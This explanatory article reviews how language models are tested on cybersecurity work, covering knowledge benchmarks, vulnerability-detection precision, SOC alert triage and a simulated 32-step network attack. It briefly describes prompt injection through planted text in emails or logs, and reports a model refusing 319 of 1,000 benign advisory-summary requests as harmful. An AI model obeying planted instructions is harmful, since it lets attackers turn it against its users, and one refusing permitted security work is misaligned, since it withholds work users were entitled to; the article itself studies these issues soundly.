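# Whether language models can do professional cybersecurity work, and how this is tested

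## Why people doubted that language models could do security work

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computer systems, networks and data from unauthorized use. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from a very large body of writing to produce text, including code. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed attempts to use these models for security. They wrote that the tasks are so professional and complex that it was "still questionable" whether models could do them efficiently. Researchers had been testing this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. From the scores, and from the gains that special training and better instructions had brought, Tian and colleagues concluded that models were gradually meeting the practical demands of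 the work. However, there were several separate arguments for doubt, and some have held up better than others.

Part of the doubt came from how language models are trained. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (da Silva and Westphall, 2024) describes the main stage of training as predicting missing words in websites, encyclopedias, books and source code. This procedure isn't aimed at security in particular. Earlier kinds of AI built for security had also left a poor impression because, according to the survey, they raised too many false alarms and gave too little explanation of why an alarm went off.

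### What the work consists of

"Security work" covers jobs that have little in common from day to day. Code reviewers read programs to find vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Penetration testers try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to report its weaknesses. They may have to produce an exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a vulnerability. Patching a vulnerability means writing a change that removes the flaw, checking that the change breaks nothing else, and installing it.

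Other people watch for attacks as they happen, working in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's alerts and investigates suspected attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how these teams usually divide the work. Junior analysts sort the incoming alerts and pass the worrying ones to more senior analysts, who investigate them in depth. The most experienced analysts look for intruders that no alert has revealed. They all use threat intelligence, which is information collected and shared about attackers and their methods.

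By 2024 researchers had tried models on nearly every kind of security work. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 300 works covering over ten kinds of use. So people doubted how well the models did the work, and whether success in an experiment would carry over to a job.

### The reasons for doubt

A security expert needs a great deal of knowledge, and much of it goes out of date. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) divides what an expert should know into 345 separate points. A model trained on a large part of the internet is probably well suited to that breadth. Staying current is harder, because people keep discovering vulnerabilities after the model's training ends. *SECURE* (2024), a benchmark that Bhusal and colleagues built around industrial control systems, includes a case of a model answering confidently about vulnerabilities newer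 than its training data. A human analyst would look them up, and a model with access to a current database can do the same, so this argument mainly applies to models working from memory.

Unlike most professionals, security workers face opponents who study their methods in order to defeat them. Attackers keep changing what they do to avoid detection, as Zhang and colleagues note, so records of last year's attacks are a poor guide to this year's. Attackers can also target the model itself. Tian and colleagues warn that an attacker may plant text in an email or a log file that the model then treats as an instruction. Attackers try to evade all detection software, but a language model has a particular weakness because its instructions and the material it inspects both reach it as text.

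Another reason for doubt was that real attacks are rare. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", meaning that the alert correctly matched a rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. This was one research facility with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect the percentages to hold for every SOC.

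The difficulty that follows from rarity is older than language models. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked it through for an imaginary small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each touches ten records, so the base rate (how common real attacks are among the cases examined) is 20 in a million. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is then

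precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

where the detection rate is the share of intrusion records that the detector flags and the false positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags by mistake. Suppose that the detector catches everything and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000. It raises 20 correct flags and about 10 false ones, for a precision of roughly two thirds. If it catches just 70% of the intrusion records, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, about 1,000 false flags bury the 20 correct ones and precision drops to around 2%. By the same sum, a detector that errs on one harmless record in a hundred, which sounds respectable, has a precision of about 0.2%. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the detector works, so it applies to a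 language model as much as to the software Axelsson had in mind.

Many alerts also make sense only to someone who knows the organisation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) gives the example of an accurate alert about a vulnerable version of Java, which analysts should ignore because the organisation has decided to tolerate it for an old system that needs it. Of the 20 SOC practitioners surveyed, 18 agreed that automated systems cannot do detection and first analysis without a human. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and the respondents were judging tools from before ChatGPT.

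A later field study suggests that some of this local knowledge may not be written down. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees gave the correct verdict in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify it correctly. If nobody has written down why an alarm is harmless, a model cannot learn the reason by reading. But the employees also made mistakes, so a model would not need to be flawless to match their accuracy.

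Finally, ignoring a real alarm and acting on a false one can both do harm. When attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool found their malicious software. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company's security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Most SOCs likewise distrust their tools' alarms and avoid any automatic decision that could interrupt the business. The same caution applies to a language model whose answers go into other systems unchecked. It helps explain why security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), who studied the question with OpenAI in 2024, expected models to support human staff rather than work alone.

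### The problem of many steps

Early trials also gave reason for scepticism. Da Silva and Westphall report that the developers of the penetration-testing tool PentestGPT first tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on their own. The models were good at suggesting what to do next, but they lost track of the situation as the session went on. In another trial, a model repeatedly gained full control of a practice machine but failed whenever the exploitation took several steps.

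This weakness looks more than temporary because small chances of failure compound over many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours by the institute's estimate. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, it is about 72%. By this reasoning, a model could do very well on every separate task and still be unreliable at the whole job.

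The calculation assumes that the model gets one attempt at each step and that the steps are independent. That assumption is often false for an agent, which is a language model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. If a command fails, the agent can usually read the error message and try something else. If the model with a 95% chance of completing each step gets one retry per step, at the same odds, its chance of failing a step falls from 5% to 0.25%, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to about 92%. If it notices only half of its failures, its chance of completing all 32 steps is about 43%. The benefit of retrying therefore depends largely on whether the agent can tell that it has gone wrong and whether its second attempt is really different from its first.

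Results from 2026 fit this reply fairly well. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 of the 32 steps on average. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In the institute's tests, models got further when they could read and write more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A larger allowance allows more retries, but it also gives models more time to work.

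Retrying carried little risk in that simulation, however, because there were no active defenders and the institute did not penalise actions that would have set off security alerts. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may expose the intruder. Retrying also helps more in some security jobs than in others. An agent that writes a patch can run the program's tests to see whether they pass, but it gets no error message if it dismisses a real attack as a harmless alert.

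### Two motives for testing, and two meanings of "efficiently"

People test models on security work because they hope models can ease security teams' workload and because they fear how others will use them. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that between 1.8 and 4 million security jobs are unfilled worldwide and that labour accounts for 80% of security operations centre (SOC) budgets. A model that reliably sorted alerts or drafted patches would help these teams a great deal.

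People fear that the same abilities help attackers. *From Promise to Peril* (2025), a position paper, lists planning attacks and writing exploit code alongside gathering threat intelligence and finding the causes of incidents. The security company Irregular is especially concerned about low-skilled attackers. Its *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, on the grounds that isolated tasks miss how each part of a real campaign depends on the others.

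A single experiment can serve both motives, but they require different evidence. According to the website OODA Loop, the SEI and OpenAI recommended making clear whether a test evaluates risk or capability. Judging risk also requires a threat model, which is an account of who might attack, how, and what they would target.

The word "efficiently" in the original doubt is also ambiguous. It can refer to accuracy, meaning whether the model finds real vulnerabilities and attacks without burying them in false reports, or to the money, computing and time the model uses. Axelsson separated these for older detection systems, using "effectiveness" for detection and false alarms and "efficiency" for the resources a system consumes and whether it can keep up with events. Accuracy also affects cost, because somebody has to check every false report. If a cheap model has low precision, the analysts' time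 can cost more than the model saves. Speed can matter as much as price, and Tian and colleagues count slow responses among the unsolved problems for models that have to detect intrusions as they happen.

### From a job to a claim of competence

Asking a model what it knows can't settle either the hopes or the fears about its ability to do security work. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*, SEI analyst Sam Perl said a model might know a lot, but questioned whether it can apply that knowledge in the right order and make trade-offs. The SEI and OpenAI advised testers to first define the real task they want to capture, then represent it properly, make the test robust, and present the results in a way that fits what they measured.

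A claim of competence rests on a chain of inference. Researchers sample tasks from a job and give them to a particular system, and someone concludes from the system's score that the model can do the job. To test whether a model can sort alerts, for example, a tester might collect a few hundred old alerts with known answers, half of them real attacks, and find that the model classifies 90% of each kind correctly.

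The 90% is the score of a model combined with a scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure) and a token budget (the amount of text it may read and write on each task). The same model might score quite differently with a different scaffold or a smaller budget. Shing-hon Lau, another SEI researcher, argued for evaluating this whole system, or the improvement it brings to a person's work.

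The sample of tasks matters just as much. In the security operations center (SOC) that Yang and colleagues studied, about one alert in ten thousand was connected with a successful attack. A system that correctly classified 90% of those alerts and 90% of the rest would raise more than a thousand false alarms there for every correct one.

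## Tests of security knowledge

Most of the early security benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, scored by the share of questions the model answered correctly. These tests cost little to run and leave little room for argument about the marking. Tian and colleagues drew much of the evidence for their favourable conclusion from them, so it matters where the questions came from and what a good mark is evidence of.

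### How researchers build a question-and-answer test

For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) chose more than 100,000 pages of official standards, research papers, books and technical specifications as sources. They cut the text into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write ten multiple-choice questions about each piece. This produced 11,000 questions.

Another model, Falcon-180B, removed questions that were badly written or had nothing to do with security, and people spent 30 hours removing more. To check the answers, the researchers had GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Mixtral model go through the questions, and human experts reviewed every one that these models flagged. The experts found that some questions had several right answers and others were out of date, such as one about the most widely used web server, which was Apache in 2015 but not in 2024. Some referred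 to a table that the reader could not see, and a few repeated mistakes from respected sources. This phase took more than 200 hours. Exactly 10,000 questions remained, and Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of them are still faulty. Experts verified every answer only in the two smallest versions, which have 80 and 500 questions.

Using models as checkers may have slightly skewed the results. A mistake in the answer key was most likely to go uncorrected if the three checking models agreed with it, which favours those models. GPT-4o, Mixtral and GPT-4-turbo did take the top three places on the 2,000-question version. They also led on the 500 questions that experts checked in full, so the effect is probably small. Other teams relied more on people to write the questions. For *SecBench*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 10,551 multiple-choice questions from open sources and then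 held a public contest to get more.

Testers also have to fix the prompt, meaning the text that the model receives with each question, and the scoring rule. Here is an invented item:

A company keeps its only backup disk in the same room as its main server. Which event is most likely to destroy both?

- A. A fire in the room
- B. An employee deleting a file by mistake
- C. The failure of the server's power supply
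- D. A forgotten password

The model is instructed to reply with one letter. The scoring program gives a point for A and nothing for any other reply, even a sensible explanation that never names a letter. Guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest should score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 62.5% corresponds to knowing half of the answers. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored only about 5% on CyberMetric, far less than guessing would, most likely because it didn't reply in the required form.

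For weaker models, the wording of the prompt can affect scores as much as knowledge does. *SecQA* (Liu, 2023) tested models with no examples and then with five solved questions in the prompt. On the same set of basic questions, adding the examples raised Llama-2-13B's score from 49.1% to 89.1% but lowered Vicuna-13B's from 76.4% to 40.0%.

### The first benchmarks

SecQA is a set of multiple-choice questions based on a single textbook, *Computer Systems Security: Planning for Success*. GPT-4 wrote the questions and researchers reviewed them. The basic version has 110 test questions, and a version meant to be harder has 100. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 98% on the harder version. Liu, who created SecQA, warned that GPT-4 might have an advantage on questions it had written itself. But GPT-3.5 did just as well, so the questions may have been easy. One sample item asks about the purpose of a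 company's guest wireless network, and a wrong option is "To bypass network security protocols", which most people could reject without having studied security.

For CyberMetric, Tihanyi and colleagues tested 25 models and asked 30 human volunteers to answer the 80-question version without help. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo each scored 96.25%. The 19 volunteers with security experience averaged 72%, and nine beginners averaged 47%. The best human score was 88.75%, from someone with a doctorate and three security certifications. The researchers disqualified the other two volunteers, who had no experience but scored 87.5% and 83.75%, for secretly using GPT-3.5. Of their errors, 92% matched the model's.

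GPT-4o scored lower on the full 10,000 questions, at 88.9%. Models had trouble with questions on which official advice had changed. For example, many older guidelines require new passwords every 30 days, while current American guidance advises against routine changes, and only a few models gave the current advice. Models without a calculator or other tools also made mistakes in simple binary arithmetic.

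Multiple choice covers only a small part of what people do with security documents, so *CyberBench* (Liu, Shi and Buford, 2024) includes a wider mix of tasks. According to Tian and colleagues, it has ten datasets and four types of task: multiple choice, summarising, classifying text, and named-entity recognition (picking out the names of things such as organisations or malicious programs). GPT-4 was again among the high scorers.

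*SECURE* tests recall of facts separately from understanding a document and reasoning about it. Its six datasets concern industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and factories. Two hold 2,036 multiple-choice questions for the model to answer from memory. In the third, the model reads descriptions of newly published vulnerabilities and marks 466 statements about them as true or false. The fourth repeats the statements without the descriptions. The vulnerabilities are newer than the models' training data, so the correct response here is to decline to answer. In the last two, the model summarises the risks in 1,000 official security advisories and calculates severity scores for 100 vulnerabilities.

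The seven models that Bhusal and colleagues tested scored between 78% and 90% on the memory questions. They differed much more on the statements that nobody could judge without the description. ChatGPT-4 correctly declined to judge them 87.9% of the time and ChatGPT-3.5 only 8.4%, even though it was just five or six points behind on the memory questions. Llama3-70B had the best score on one of the memory sets but correctly declined only 27.1% of the time. For someone seeking advice about a power plant, the difference in declining probably matters more than a few points of recall.

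The other results were also mixed. ChatGPT-4's severity scores were off by an average of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 10, although a simple program can calculate them exactly. Gemini-Pro wrote slightly better risk summaries than ChatGPT-4 by the benchmark's measure, but Google's service refused 319 of the 1,000 requests as potentially harmful.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 CyberMetric-80 was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to separate them. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested 45 models on it, and the lowest score was 83.8%, from the very small Llama 3.2 3B. The experienced volunteers had averaged 72%, although the models were given five solved examples and the volunteers had none.

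Keppler and colleagues also assembled tests from professional certification exams. They collected the questions from websites where candidates share exam material, then checked the answers by hand. A model scored a point only if it chose every correct option and no wrong one. They used 80%, a typical pass mark, as a stand-in for the level of a certified professional.

| Test | Questions | Best score | Models at 80% or above |
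|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-80 | 80 | 100% | 45 of 45 |
| Cisco networking | 200 | 91.5% | 14 of 45 |
| Fortinet, industrial control systems | 43 | 88.4% | 23 of 45 |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 81.1% | 1 of 45 |
| Fortinet NSE | 141 | 62.4% | 0 of 45 |

Models did well on general concepts and on Cisco networking, which people discuss widely online. They did worse on ISA/IEC 62443, a formal standard for securing industrial control systems, and worst on the detailed settings of products made by the security company Fortinet. Keppler and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained little about such topics. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on ISA/IEC 62443. It got 43 of 53 questions right, and one fewer would have put it below the 80% pass mark. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 73.6%.

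The comparison with the pass mark is rough. Candidates tend to share the questions they found difficult or surprising, which may make these tests harder than the real exams. But the questions were on public websites, so some models may have been trained on them.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested some models on both knowledge questions and practical tasks, so the two kinds of result can be compared. The knowledge questions included 4,500 from CyberMetric and about 2,000 from an older set called SecEval. The practical tests included Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string. They also included cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps.

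| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% | – |

The drop from the knowledge scores to the practical ones, which Sanz-Gómez and colleagues emphasise, proves little by itself, because 89% on one test and 31% on another are not on a common scale. Test makers can choose harder or easier tasks, and guessing earns marks only in multiple choice. The differences between the models are better evidence. All four scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, yet alias1 solved about three times as many Cybench tasks as Qwen3-32B. Four models are a small sample, but among them the CyberMetric score gave no useful indication of which would do better on practical tasks.

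The models did no better in the other practical tests. On 27 tasks involving the security of robots, alias1 solved six. In 20-minute contests where each side attacked the other's systems and defended its own, alias1 beat GPT-5 on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues treat such results as success rates of 20–40%. But the share of contests a model wins would not rise if both sides improved equally, so it is a poor measure of how capable either model is. The researchers' company, Alias Robotics, also developed alias0 and alias1. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the link between these scores and professional competence.

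Both sets of results describe older models, the most advanced of which were of the generation of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 have appeared since. Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack three times, which suggests that multi-step performance has risen considerably. Scores on CyberMetric-80 were already near the maximum.

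### From an exam mark to competence

Certification exams work fairly well for people because a good mark usually reflects practical experience and a wider understanding of the field. A network engineer who passes one has often spent years configuring equipment, and remembers many of the answers from having needed them. Nobody can memorise the whole field, so a good result on a sample of questions suggests that the person understands more than the questions cover. An employer can also ask about past jobs. Among the CyberMetric volunteers, those with experience scored about 26 points higher than the beginners, which is consistent with exam marks reflecting experience.

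A model can learn the same answers from text without ever having configured anything. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of practical skill than a person's, and researchers have to test separately whether models that score well also have that skill. GPT-3.5 scored 90% on CyberMetric-80, slightly above the best human volunteer, yet it was one of the models that lost track of penetration tests when PentestGPT's developers tried them without the tool. The two disqualified volunteers scored about as well as the leading experts with GPT-3.5's help, but those scores were not evidence that they could run a company's network.

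Exam writers also choose questions that separate skilled people from unskilled ones, but these questions may not separate skilled models from unskilled ones. *SECURE* has questions labelled for novices and for experts. On one of the memory sets, models did about 2% better on the expert questions than on the novice ones. An obscure term is hard for a person who has rarely seen it, but a model may have read its definition many times. When the models had to check statements against an unfamiliar document, they did about 5% worse on the expert questions, as we would expect people to do.

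Even among people, more experience may not mean a higher score. Bhusal and colleagues gave 75 of the SECURE questions to seven doctoral students and seven working professionals. The students averaged 77.3% and the professionals 72.2%. With only 14 participants, the difference could easily be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat the score as a measure of professional skill.

These tests were useful because security work requires broad knowledge, and in 2023 it was far from obvious that a general-purpose model had it. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B answered fewer than half of SecQA's basic questions correctly. Dolly 2, another model from that year, scored 27% on the full CyberMetric set, about the score expected from guessing. Some models failed these tests, so the high scores of GPT-4 and its successors were informative.

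Tian and colleagues concluded from SecQA and CyberMetric that models have a strong foundation in security knowledge and can apply it effectively. The scores are much better evidence of knowledge than of the ability to apply it. Low scores are also useful because they show where a model needs help. For example, a model that scores 62% on questions about Fortinet's products from memory should at least consult the manual before changing a firewall's settings.

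## Deciding whether code is vulnerable and whether an alert is real

A model can't look up which parts of a company's own software are vulnerable, or which of last night's alerts came from an intruder, the way it can look up a firewall setting in a manual. Someone has to weigh the evidence in each case. Most cases are harmless, so whether a model saves its users work or adds to it depends largely on how many false alarms it raises.

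### Recall, precision and false positives

Suppose that a model inspects a program one function at a time (a function is a named block of code that does one job) and flags those that it considers vulnerable. Its recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that it flags, its false positive rate is the share of the harmless ones that it flags, and its precision is again the share of flags that are correct. Axelsson's formula for intrusion detection carries over, with recall in place of the detection rate:

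precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When vulnerabilities are rare and false alarms greatly outnumber correct flags, precision is roughly recall times the base rate, divided by the false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate then almost doubles precision, while raising recall from 90% to 100% increases it by only about a tenth.

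### A test on 150 functions

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, gave seven models 150 functions written in C, Java and Python, of which 78 were vulnerable and 72 were harmless. Six were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The seventh, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, is a specialised model that the researchers built, so they had an interest in how it compared. All the models received the same instructions and had to label each function vulnerable or harmless. The last column of the table applies the formula to a program in which one function in a hundred is vulnerable.

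| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the test | Precision at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 85.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 77.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | 70.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 73.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 69.9% | 2.1% |
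| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 68.0% | 1.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall. It flagged 72 of the vulnerable functions and 31 of the harmless ones, for a precision of about 70%. At the same rates, in a program with 10,000 functions of which 100 are vulnerable, it would flag 92 of the vulnerable functions and about 4,260 of the harmless ones. Its precision would fall to about 2%, and a reviewer would read about 47 flagged functions for each real vulnerability. The specialised model would flag 85 vulnerable functions and about 960 harmless ones, for a precision of about 8%, or one real vulnerability in every 12 flags.

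Dahiya and colleagues' conclusion that such false positive rates make the general models unusable in any production workflow seems too strong, because whether they are usable depends on what the flags are for. If each flag interrupts a programmer or blocks a release, a precision of 2% is too low to be useful. But the flags could save work for a security team that had planned to read all 10,000 functions and could accept missing some vulnerabilities. Reading only the roughly 4,350 functions that Sonnet flags would find 92 of the 100 vulnerabilities. Reading the roughly 1,050 that the specialised model flags would find 85, whereas a random selection of that size would contain only about ten.

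The base rate also depends on how people use the model. If another tool has already narrowed the search so that one in ten functions is vulnerable, precision rises to about 19% for Sonnet and 49% for the specialised model. All these figures assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same outside the test, which they may not. If the 72 harmless functions looked more suspicious than ordinary code does, the models would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.

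The specialised model's lead over Codex, the best general model, is also less certain than the percentages make it look. It raised seven false alarms to Codex's 11 and correctly flagged 66 functions to Codex's 64, and differences that small could be luck. Its lead over the other five models in false alarms is much wider, partly because Dahiya and colleagues trained it to answer "harmless" when in doubt, which lowers the false positive rate but also lowers recall somewhat. It also used fewer tokens, averaging 218 per function compared with 572 for Codex and 3,961 for Sonnet, which matters when scanning a large program.

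The general models instead tended to label code vulnerable. Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash each flagged 103 of the 150 functions. Dahiya and colleagues attribute this to training data, in which writing about security mostly shows vulnerable code. The problem was worst in C, where programmers manage memory by hand. Four of the six general models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable C functions, but at most 58% of the C functions each one flagged were vulnerable. They seem to have flagged code for features that are risky in general but appear in nearly every C program.

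A model got credit for a vulnerable function only if it named the exact type of flaw from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Models often confused related types, such as weak encryption and passwords written into the code, so some of the recorded misses may be cases where the model detected a flaw but misclassified it. GPT-5.4 also ran without its reasoning mode, so its results probably understate what it could do. The models tested were not the strongest of December 2026. Dahiya and colleagues tried to include Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but their requests were refused as a cybersecurity risk.

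### Earlier warnings about the test data

Researchers reported high scores on this kind of task for years before anyone looked closely at the functions in the tests. Most of the large collections came from commits (recorded changes to a project's code). The people who built them found commits that fixed a known vulnerability and labeled every changed function as vulnerable. But these commits often change functions that weren't vulnerable, because programmers also tidy up nearby code or adjust other functions to match the fix.

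In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 50 functions labeled as vulnerable in Devign, a popular collection, and found that only 24% were. They also cite an earlier check that found 25% for another collection, BigVul. Another problem is that in one collection, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test set also appeared in the training set, so a model could get those right from memory.

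To correct these faults, Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They used stricter labelling rules, removed the copies, and put older code in the training set and newer code in the test set. Checks on samples found that 86–92% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct. StarCoder2, a code-writing model, had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. Vulnerable functions make up about 4.5% of BigVul and 3% of PrimeVul. This difference can explain little of the drop, so most of the original score must have come from the faults in the data.

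Ding and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. It did no better than random guessing, even when told to reason step by step. The two versions often differ by only about a line, so a model that judges code by whether it generally looks risky will treat them alike.

Ding and colleagues also criticised the usual measures, accuracy and F1. On PrimeVul, a program that called every function harmless would be 97% accurate but find no vulnerabilities. Its F1 score would be zero, but F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, even though false alarms are the harder problem when almost all code is harmless. The researchers proposed setting a detector to keep its false positive rate below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and then measuring the share of vulnerabilities it misses. If one function in a hundred were vulnerable, a detector that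 found only half of the vulnerabilities at that rate would still be right in about half of its alerts. The lowest false positive rate in the 2026 experiment was 9.7%.

Even with cleaner labels, a function's code may not be enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that 88% of them posed the problem as a yes-or-no question about a single function. They doubted that this question usually has an answer. In one of their examples, a function divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. If that number is zero, the program crashes, so an attacker who can make it zero can disable the program. But the code that calls the function may check for zero first, which nobody can tell by reading the function alone.

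To find out how common this is, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that three popular collections label as vulnerable. They confirmed that 151 were vulnerable, and identifying each of these required information from outside the function, usually what values it would receive or what another function did. They then tried to imagine a surrounding program that would make each of 90 functions labelled as secure vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

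Word counts may help explain how models scored so well even if the answer is not in the function. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word appeared in a function. Its F1 was 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published method, and 62% on Devign, compared with 68%. On a third collection, DiverseVul, it did much worse, with 11% compared with 48%. These results don't prove that the published methods also relied on word counts, but they do mean that a high score on BigVul or Devign is not evidence that a model understands code.

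By this argument, most single functions can't be judged with certainty, but a guess can still be useful. A function that never checks its input is a better place to look for a vulnerability than one that does, even if a caller turns out to check the input first. In some of the false alarms in the 2026 experiment, the model may have noticed a real weakness that the rest of the program guards against. The sampled code was also mostly in C, and other languages may differ.

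*SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that general models still had difficulty recognising vulnerable code when they saw only fragments of a program. GPT-oss-120B, a larger one, was more precise than the smaller models but still missed many vulnerabilities. A small model trained for the purpose did better on the same fragments. Missing context therefore does not fully explain the general models' difficulty, unless the training taught the small model to use the kind of surface clues that the word-counting classifier used.

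### Reading the whole project and running it

Models no longer have to judge functions in isolation. An agent can open the rest of the project, find every place that calls a suspicious function, and see whether the callers check what they pass to it. It can also build and run the program to check whether the suspected failure happens. Risse and colleagues had suggested both giving the model the entire project as context and requiring a test case that demonstrates the vulnerability. They considered the second approach much stronger.

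Running code to confirm that flagged vulnerabilities are real can greatly increase precision. Suppose a second step checked Sonnet's 92 correct flags and roughly 4,260 false ones, confirming 90% of the real vulnerabilities and wrongly confirming only 1% of the harmless functions. About 83 correct findings and 43 false ones would remain, raising precision from 2% to about 66%. The two rates are invented, but they show why the first step can produce many false alarms and still be useful if the second is strict and practical to run on thousands of candidates.

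Some security companies already design their systems this way. SecurityBrief UK describes a specification from the networking company Cisco that assigns detection, triage and validation to separate roles, because a model simply told to look for flaws in a project can produce many unverified results, some of them invented. The specification does not measure how well this design works. In an experiment on web applications, Dahiya and colleagues also left the final confirmation to fixed program checks.

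A demonstration can prove that a vulnerability exists, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the code is safe, because the agent may have tried the wrong input or set the program up incorrectly. Some vulnerabilities also cause no visible failure. If a website shows one customer another customer's records, the program may be running exactly as written, and the agent has to know who is supposed to see which records to recognize the problem. So the full-project approach helps more with false alarms than with missed vulnerabilities, though it addresses the objection about missing context fairly well.

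### What an alert-investigation test gives the model

Alerts are harder to confirm, because an analyst can't rerun a login to find out whether an intruder made it. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe triage as a process in which the analyst combines the alert with other information, such as the affected machine's importance and vulnerabilities, to decide whether the alert deserves investigation or is a false alarm. Most tests of models start after that decision, with an attack that is known to have happened.

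Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *ExCyTIn-Bench*, from the records of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. They simulated eight attacks on the company, modelled on real ones that included ransomware and business email account takeovers. The company's systems recorded the attackers' actions along with ordinary activity in 57 database tables.

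Wu and colleagues drew a graph of each attack to generate the questions. The graph links every alert to the things it mentions, such as a user account, a file or an internet address, so two alerts that mention the same account are two steps apart. A language model then wrote questions that start from one alert and ask for something linked to another, so that the agent has to follow the connections between them. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test.

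The agent receives the question, some background about the starting alert, and access to the database. It has to query the tables to find out how they are organised. In one example, the shortest solution takes two steps, identifying a user from the sign-in records and then using that identity to find the account's security identifier. GPT-4o took a longer route through two sets of email records but still found the answer.

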